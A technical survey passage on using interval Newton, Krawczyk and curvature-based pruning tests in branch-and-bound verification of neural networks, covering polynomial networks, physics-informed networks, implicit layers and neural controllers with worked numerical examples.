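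HITAB could run Hansen's test with almost no extra computation. If $h_{ii}$ is a diagonal entry of the Hessian at the center and $L_H$ is the Hessian's Lipschitz constant, that entry stays negative on the whole box whenever

$$h_{ii}+L_H\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j r_j^2}<0 .$$

This condition is much harder to satisfy than the one based on an interval enclosure. In the example, $f''(0)=-0.272$, and adding the two neurons' constants gives $L_H=4$. The test would delete boxes centered at zero only up to a half-width of 0.068, whereas the interval enclosure was enough to delete a box with a half-width of 1.

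*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to Hansen's setting. The layers of a polynomial network multiply linear functions of the input together instead of applying activation functions, so the network has derivatives of every order. The paper's verifier, VPN, bounds every entry of the Hessian with interval arithmetic, splits the input box at the middle of its widest side, and discards boxes based on bounds on the function's value.

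VPN uses the Hessian to compensate for negative curvature. On a box with sides $[l_i,u_i]$, it replaces the margin by

$$m(x)+\alpha\sum_i(x_i-l_i)(x_i-u_i).$$

The added sum is zero at the corners and negative inside, so the new function is never above the margin. If $\alpha$ is at least half the size of the most negative eigenvalue, the new function is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. On the two-neuron example, with $\alpha=0.640$, the minimum is again 1.288.

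Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested VPN on image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. VPN computes $\alpha$ only once for each verification problem, so a concavity test on smaller boxes would need new Hessian enclosures. They write that their approach could in theory apply to any twice-differentiable network.

In control research, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds a similar bound, on the norm of the Hessian, to a branch-and-bound search. The bound prunes many more boxes with slightly more computation per box. Because the norm does not capture the sign of the curvature, the bound cannot show that the function bends downward.

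GenBaB, a 2024 method by Shi and colleagues for general nonlinearities, splits the input ranges of individual neurons and puts linear bounds on each piece. These bounds can follow the shape of each activation function, as the chords did in the example, and the method does not need the network's second derivatives.

### Networks that solve differential equations

The most direct bounds on diagonal second derivatives come from work on physics-informed neural networks. Such a network approximates the solution of a differential equation, and its residual measures how far it is from satisfying the equation at each point. Burgers' equation, for example, contains a second derivative in space, so a guaranteed bound on the residual requires an enclosure of that derivative.

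Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, extended CROWN to compute one. If $y$ is the input to a neuron, the chain rule gives the second derivative of its output as

$$\frac{\partial^2\sigma(y)}{\partial x_i^2}=\sigma''(y)\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+\sigma'(y)\,\frac{\partial^2y}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

∂-CROWN bounds each part of the computation above and below by linear functions and carries these bounds through the layers. This gives signed upper and lower bounds on each diagonal second derivative, for a network of any depth. To apply Hansen's test, one would only need to check whether an upper bound is negative.

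Linear bounds were much better than interval arithmetic on a Burgers network with two inputs and eight hidden layers of 20 neurons. Eiras and colleagues gave each method 10,000 seconds to bound the squared residual. Interval arithmetic reached a bound of 2,780 after 5 million splits, while ∂-CROWN, which uses linear bounds, reached 13 after 130,000 splits. A longer run of ∂-CROWN lowered the bound to 0.103.

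That run took about 78 hours on a laptop and made 2 million splits, each into four boxes, or about 0.035 seconds per box for the whole residual. On the hard aircraft instance, α,β-CROWN without clipping took about 3.5 microseconds per box, roughly 10,000 times less. The hardware and the networks differ, but a second-derivative test this slow would have to avoid a great many splits to be worthwhile.

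Eiras and colleagues split the box with the largest gap between its sampled and guaranteed values, and do not use the sign of a second derivative to remove boxes. Guaranteed bounds are useful because sampling can miss large residuals. On a network for a diffusion equation, the largest squared residual was 0.0011 in 10,000 random samples but 21.09 in a million. The guaranteed upper bound was 21.34.

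Later work extends these derivative bounds. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) gives a recursive algorithm that bounds partial derivatives of any order on a box. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalizes neural networks in the proof language Lean, encloses second derivatives of small smooth networks to bound their residuals. Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, use interval arithmetic to enclose the true solutions of ordinary differential equations. All three are meant to certify how accurate a solution is. A program searching for the lowest output of a smooth network could also use the second-derivative bounds for Hansen's test.

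## Interval Newton steps on networks: gradients, equilibria and fixed points

The concavity test needs only the diagonal of a network's Hessian. Hansen's interval Newton step needs an enclosure of the whole matrix, but it can shrink a box around a stationary point very quickly. It also works on equations in general, so it could be useful where a network is part of an equation, for example in finding the point at which a neural controller holds a system at rest.

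### What a Newton step proves

Let $g$ be a smooth map from $n$ variables to $n$ values, and let $J(X)$ enclose its matrix of first derivatives on a box $X$ with center $\hat x$. An interval Newton step computes a box $N(X)$ that contains $\hat x-A^{-1}g(\hat x)$ for every matrix $A$ in $J(X)$. By the mean value theorem, every zero of $g$ in $X$ must also lie in $N(X)$. Kearfott (1998), in *Interval Newton Methods*, gives the two main consequences:

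- If $N(X)$ and $X$ do not overlap, $X$ contains no zero.
- If $N(X)$ lies in the interior of $X$, then $X$ contains exactly one zero.

The zero is unique because every matrix in $J(X)$ is invertible. If $y$ and $z$ were both zeros, then $A(y-z)=0$ for some $A$ in $J(X)$, so $y=z$. This argument needs bounds on derivatives. Slopes measured from $\hat x$ only compare other points with $\hat x$, so they cannot rule out two zeros elsewhere in the box.

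Krawczyk's 1969 version, which Hansen mentions as a suitable alternative to his own, avoids dividing by intervals. It uses an ordinary matrix $Y$, usually an approximate inverse of the Jacobian at the center, and computes

$$K(X)=\hat x-Y\,g(\hat x)+\big(I-Y\,J(X)\big)(X-\hat x).$$

The same two conclusions hold for $K(X)$, as *Period doubling in the Rossler system* (2007) explains. In *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020) credit Moore with recognizing in 1977 that Krawczyk's method could prove that a solution exists. They use the method to certify approximate solutions of polynomial equations. In one case, they certify 3,264 real solutions of a system known to have at most 3,264.

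Proving that a zero exists can be much easier than ruling zeros out everywhere else. *Central configurations in planar n-body problem* (Moczurad and Zgliczyński, 2019) describes a search for every arrangement of equal masses that would collapse toward its center of mass without changing shape. Krawczyk's method easily confirmed each arrangement once the program was close to it, but excluding the other boxes took most of the work. The search took 24 seconds for five bodies, about an hour for six and almost a hundred hours for seven. A verifier that looks for stationary points of a margin has the same time-consuming task of excluding boxes, and it doesn't need to prove that a stationary point exists.

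### A smooth network and its ReLU counterpart

The network $f(x)=\mathrm{softplus}(x)+\mathrm{softplus}(-x)$ has its minimum at zero, where it equals about 1.386. Its derivative is $\tanh(x/2)$, and its second derivative lies in $[0.3558,\,0.5]$ on the box $[-1,\,1.2]$. From the center, 0.1, the Newton step gives

$$0.1-\frac{0.04996}{[0.3558,\,0.5]}\approx[-0.0404,\,0.0001].$$

This interval is inside the box, so the box contains exactly one stationary point. A second step narrows the interval to a width of about 0.000008. Krawczyk's method also proves uniqueness on the original box, but its image, $[-0.202,\,0.169]$, is about nine times as wide as the first Newton image.

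The function can be bounded more tightly on the smaller interval. Plain interval arithmetic gives $f\ge0.577$ on $[-1,\,1.2]$ but $f\ge1.366$ on what remains after one Newton step. If the initial box is $[-3,3]$ and the property is $f>1.3$, the program can discard all of $[-1,\,1.2]$ without splitting it, because the Newton step removes most of the interval and the bound of $1.366$ rules out a violation in the rest.

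Replacing softplus with ReLU gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$. The derivative is now $-1$ to the left of zero and 1 to the right. It has no finite derivative bound at the jump, but its slopes from 0.1 are finite. They are 0 for points on the right, and they approach $2/0.1=20$ for points just left of zero. The slope enclosure is $[0,20]$, and the step gives

$$0.1-\frac{1}{[0,20]}=(-\infty,\,0.05].$$

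The program keeps $[-1,\,0.05]$. Further steps from the midpoint leave intervals about 0.29 and 0.10 wide. Each step from a midpoint $c$ removes everything beyond $c/2$ on the same side of zero as $c$. This is at least half the interval, but far less than the smooth version removes. Bisection and the monotonicity test would do nearly as well. If the program bisects at 0.1, the derivative is exactly 1 on the right half, so it can delete that half without a Newton step.

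Smoothing the ReLU does not necessarily help. With the sharpened softplus at $\beta=20$, the second derivative ranges from almost zero to 10 on the same box. The interval left after the Newton step is $[-1,\,0.024]$, hardly smaller than with the ReLU.

With several inputs, the Newton step has one advantage over the monotonicity test, because preconditioning combines partial derivatives. A ReLU verifier can get a similar benefit from first derivatives alone. Take

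$$f=x_1+x_2+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

on a box where both ReLUs may switch. Each partial derivative lies in $[-1,3]$, so the monotonicity test fails. But raising both inputs together leaves $x_1-x_2$ unchanged, and $f$ rises by exactly 2 for each unit. A program that bounded the derivative in this direction could discard the box, except for points where $x_1$ or $x_2$ is at its lower limit in the initial box.

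### Kinks in a gradient and kinks in an equation

A ReLU network is continuous but its gradient jumps, so a Newton step is easier on an equation involving the network's output than on one involving its gradient.

Kearfott, in *Treating Non-Smooth Functions as Smooth Functions in Global Optimization*, gives an example of each kind. The equation $|x^2-x|-2x+2=0$ has a solution at $x=1$, where the absolute value has a kink. Starting from $[0.7,\,1.1]$, the interval Newton method reduces the width from 0.4 to 0.00036 in six steps and proves on the third that a solution exists. Each later step reduces the width to about a third of its previous value. With a smooth function, each step would eventually roughly square the width.

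Convergence is slower because the slopes on the two sides of the kink stay different however small the interval becomes. If the difference is too large compared with the slopes, the method may not converge at all. Kearfott proves that a very accurate approximate solution can restore fast convergence and make it possible to verify that a solution exists.

Kearfott's other example minimizes $\max\{2-x^2,\,x^2\}$ on $[1,5]$. The minimum is at $x=1$, where the gradient jumps from $-2$ to $2$. Any enclosure of the second derivative there is the whole real line, which makes an ordinary Newton step useless. From $x=3$, he gets slopes in $[2,20]$, so the step gives $[0,\,2.7]$ and reduces the box to $[1,\,2.7]$. He says this proves a critical point exists, but the theorem does not apply because $[0,\,2.7]$ is not contained in $[1,5]$. The reduction is still valid.

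### The edge of the initial box

Even with a smooth network, a Newton step can be applied without restriction only to interior boxes, because a box that touches a face of the initial box may contain a minimizer on that face that is not a stationary point. Suppose a program cuts each side of a five-dimensional initial box into four slices, which makes $4^5=1{,}024$ boxes. Only the $2^5=32$ boxes made from the middle slices, about 3%, touch no face of the initial box.

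The sign tests can discard some boxes that touch the edge of the domain, because they narrow down where on the edge a minimizer could be. If the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is positive throughout, the minimum must be where $x_1$ is smallest. The program can then discard the upper three of the four slices in that coordinate, or 75% of the boxes, even if they touch other faces. If the second derivative with respect to $x_1$ is strictly negative, the function is concave in $x_1$ and the minimum must be at one end of that coordinate's range, so the program can discard the two middle slices, or 50% of the boxes.

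Those counts use Ratz's edge rules; Hansen's own are more conservative. When the derivative is positive, his program would delete only 48 boxes completely and keep some edge points from each of the rest. His concavity test would delete the 32 interior boxes, reduce 160 others to a face and leave 832 unchanged.

Finer slicing lets the Newton step apply to a larger share of the boxes, but that share grows slowly. With five inputs, each side needs 16 slices before more than half the boxes are in the interior, which makes over a million boxes in total.

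Kearfott (1992), in *An Interval Branch and Bound Algorithm for Bound Constrained Optimization Problems*, handled the boundary of the search region by separating its faces, which Hansen had advised against doing at the start. For each variable in turn, Kearfott's program creates one box for the lower face, one for the upper face and one for the region between them. On a face, it applies the Newton step only to the derivatives with respect to the variables that can still vary.

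In eight dimensions, full separation would produce $3^8=6{,}561$ pieces, but on an eight-variable Levy function Kearfott's program made only 143 calls to its Newton routine and never stored more than 33 boxes. The program compares each new piece with the incumbent before storing it, so it can discard a face without dividing it further.

Kearfott also ran the program on a version of the three-hump camel function without its sixth-power term. On $[-4,4]\times[-4,4]$, this moves the global minimum from the origin to the edge points $(4,2)$ and $(-4,-2)$. The program finished after ten calls to the Newton routine and three bisections. (The paper prints the second point as $(-4,2)$, where the function is higher.)

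Kearfott found separating the faces worthwhile but had no solid statistics on how much it helped. Changing the preconditioner had much less effect than when he solved systems of equations. He suggested that the Newton step matters less in optimization, where a good incumbent already removes many boxes. A verifier's known threshold would have the same effect.

### An early search over network outputs

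de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, came close to putting Hansen's tests together on a network. They wanted to find the highest output of a trained network so that a reinforcement-learning controller could choose its best action. Their program evaluates the network at box midpoints, discards boxes by the signs of derivatives and keeps the parts of the edge where a maximum could lie. It used a version of the monotonicity test nine years before ReluVal, on networks with a single hidden layer of hyperbolic-tangent neurons or radial basis functions.

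The program also shrinks boxes with what de Weerdt and colleagues call a Newton step. This step combines bounds on the first derivatives with the best output found so far, so it appears to search for inputs whose output could reach that value, much like Tapamo Kahou's pruning test. It does not search for zeros of the gradient.

In tests on random networks with one to three inputs, this step slowed the basic interval search on the radial-basis networks. The derivative bounds were too loose to shrink the boxes much, and computing them took extra time.

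Shrinking worked better with linear bounds. For the hyperbolic-tangent networks, de Weerdt and colleagues put a line above and below each neuron's activation function and added the lines to bound the whole output. They then removed the part of the box where the upper bound was below the best output found. This was the fastest method they tried on these networks when there were two or three inputs, although shrinking helped less as the number of neurons grew. It closely resembles the relaxed clipping that Zhou and colleagues published 16 years later, which uses a known threshold instead of the best output found.

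No network verifier seems to apply an interval Newton or Krawczyk step to the gradient of a margin. VPN, the polynomial-network verifier, would be a natural place to try one because it already encloses the Hessian, but its image classifiers have far more inputs than the problems on which these steps usually work well.

### Fixed points of implicit layers

Some networks contain implicit layers, which compute their output $s$ from an input $x$ by repeating $s\leftarrow g(x,s)$ until $s$ stops changing. The output is then a fixed point, a solution of $s=g(x,s)$. To verify such a network, a program must enclose the fixed points for every input in a given box.

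Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, bound the fixed points of monDEQs, a type of network designed so that applying its layer repeatedly converges to a unique fixed point. Their tool, Craft, applies the layer to a whole set of possible states. When the new set lies inside the previous one, it contains the fixed point for every input in the box. Craft can then apply the layer a few more times to tighten the set.

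This check resembles Krawczyk's, since both test whether a set's image lies inside the set. But Craft uses the layer's own map and relies on the network's design for uniqueness. For an arbitrary map, containment would not rule out other fixed points. For example, $s\mapsto s^3$ maps $[-0.5,\,0.5]$ into itself but also has fixed points at $-1$ and $1$.

Müller and colleagues illustrate the method with a layer of two ReLUs:

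$$s_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5s_1-0.1s_2+0.1(x_1+x_2)\big),$$

$$s_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.1s_1+0.5s_2+0.1(x_2-x_1)\big).$$

The output is $s_1-s_2$, and the task is to prove that it is positive when $x_1$ lies in $[0.15,\,0.25]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.45,\,0.55]$.

An interval Newton step can solve these equations, but the resulting box is not enough to prove the property. If both $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie in $[0,\,0.3]$, both ReLUs are active and the equations are linear. Their solution is

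$$s_1=\frac{3x_1+2x_2}{13},\qquad s_2=\frac{3x_2-2x_1}{13}.$$

The smallest box containing all these solutions is about $[0.104,\,0.142]\times[0.065,\,0.104]$. The lower end for $s_1$ equals the upper end for $s_2$, so the box gives a lower bound of exactly zero for the output. The true output, $(5x_1-x_2)/13$, is never below 0.015. The bound is loose because the box does not record that $s_1$ and $s_2$ depend on the same inputs.

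Craft proves the property with zonotopes, which preserve such dependencies. Its form of zonotope also makes the containment check practical, because the work grows as the cube of the number of state variables instead of the sixth power. Müller and colleagues report that Craft was about 100 times faster than earlier methods for monDEQs and achieved 25% higher certified accuracy.

A Newton-based verifier could also preserve the dependencies by keeping the solution as a function of $x_1$ and $x_2$. It might be more useful for implicit layers without a built-in guarantee of a unique fixed point, because its containment check would prove that each input has exactly one in the box.

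### Invariant boxes and neural controllers

When a network controls a physical system, its output helps determine how the system's state changes. A set is forward invariant if the system can never leave it once inside. Proving that such a set contains no unsafe states shows that a system starting inside it will always be safe.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, look for invariant boxes. On each face, they bound the rate of change of the variable fixed there. If that variable cannot decrease on the lower faces or increase on the upper faces, no trajectory can leave the box.

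Bounding the system and its controller separately would not capture the controller's stabilizing effect. Suppose the state follows $\dot x=x+u$, and CROWN shows that the controller's output $u$ stays within 0.1 of $-2x$ on $[-1,1]$. Adding the separate ranges of $x$ and $u$ gives a rate of change anywhere in $[-3.1,\,3.1]$. Combining the linear terms first shows that the rate is within 0.1 of $-x$. The rate is at least 0.9 at $x=-1$ and at most $-0.9$ at $x=1$, so the box $[-1,1]$ is invariant.

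Harapanahalli and colleagues do the same in higher dimensions by combining interval bounds on the system's Jacobian with CROWN's linear bounds on the controller. From one invariant box, they can follow the motion of its bounds to find a series of smaller boxes that the system enters in turn. They demonstrate the method on a system with eight state variables. The method needs no Newton or Krawczyk step because it checks the direction of motion on the box's faces instead of solving for the equilibrium.

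### Lyapunov conditions near an equilibrium

To prove that a system approaches an equilibrium, a verifier shows that a Lyapunov function $V$ decreases at every point in a region except the equilibrium itself. The rate of decrease is zero at the equilibrium, so no box containing that point can have a positive lower bound on the rate, however small the box or tight the bounds. Boxes near the equilibrium must also be small, because the rate is close to zero there.

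Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by checking only a thin shell, which leaves out the area near the equilibrium. Checking the whole region except a small ball around the equilibrium can prove more, but it still does not show that the system settles at the equilibrium once it is inside the ball.

Bounds on derivatives can cover the missing region. Let the system be $\dot x=F(x)$ with an equilibrium at zero, and let $V=x^\top Px$ for a positive definite matrix $P$. On a box around zero, the mean value theorem gives $F(x)=Ax$ for some matrix $A$ in the Jacobian enclosure. The rate of decrease is therefore

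$$-x^\top(PA+A^\top P)x.$$

If $-(PA+A^\top P)$ is positive definite for every matrix in the enclosure, $V$ decreases everywhere in the box except at zero.

For example, if $F(x)=x-2\tanh x$ and $V=x^2$, the derivative of $F$ lies in $[-1,\,-0.57]$ on $[-0.5,\,0.5]$, so $V$ decreases at a rate of at least $1.14x^2$. This proves the condition on the whole interval without leaving out a ball.

The argument can work even for ReLU controllers with a kink at the equilibrium. If $F(x)=x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, then $F(x)$ equals $-x$ for positive $x$ and $-2x$ for negative $x$. The slopes from zero lie in $[-2,-1]$, so $V$ decreases at a rate of at least $2x^2$. The proof needs only slopes of $F$, which are finite, whereas a ReLU network's gradient has jumps that a Newton step must handle.

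This derivative argument does not need a Newton step if the equilibrium is known exactly. But a trained controller may shift it slightly. Suppose the first system becomes $F(x)=x-2\tanh x+0.01$. At $x=0.005$, the state now moves away from zero, so $V=x^2$ increases and the original Lyapunov condition is false. A Newton step from zero on $[-0.5,\,0.5]$ gives

$$0-\frac{0.01}{[-1,\,-0.57]}\approx[0.010,\,0.018].$$

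This proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in the original interval and shows where to center a new Lyapunov function.

### Equations for switching times

Interval Newton methods appear in work on piecewise linear networks when the unknown is a time. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks whose state changes continuously and follows a different linear rule in each region. The paper's program combines interval Newton steps with bisection to find when a trajectory first reaches a boundary between regions. Until then, the trajectory follows a single linear rule and is a smooth function of time, so the kinks at the boundaries do not slow the Newton step.

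Chen (2026), in *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, uses Krawczyk's method in a similar way, though without a neural network, to show that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can keep cycling between policies instead of converging. The averaged dynamics jump whenever the preferred policy changes, but once the order of the six policies in the cycle is fixed, the switching conditions form a smooth system of nine equations. Three unknowns describe the starting point, and six determine how long each policy lasts. Chen uses Krawczyk's method to prove that this system has exactly one solution in a box of radius $10^{-30}$, and separate checks confirm that the trajectory switches policies in the assumed order.
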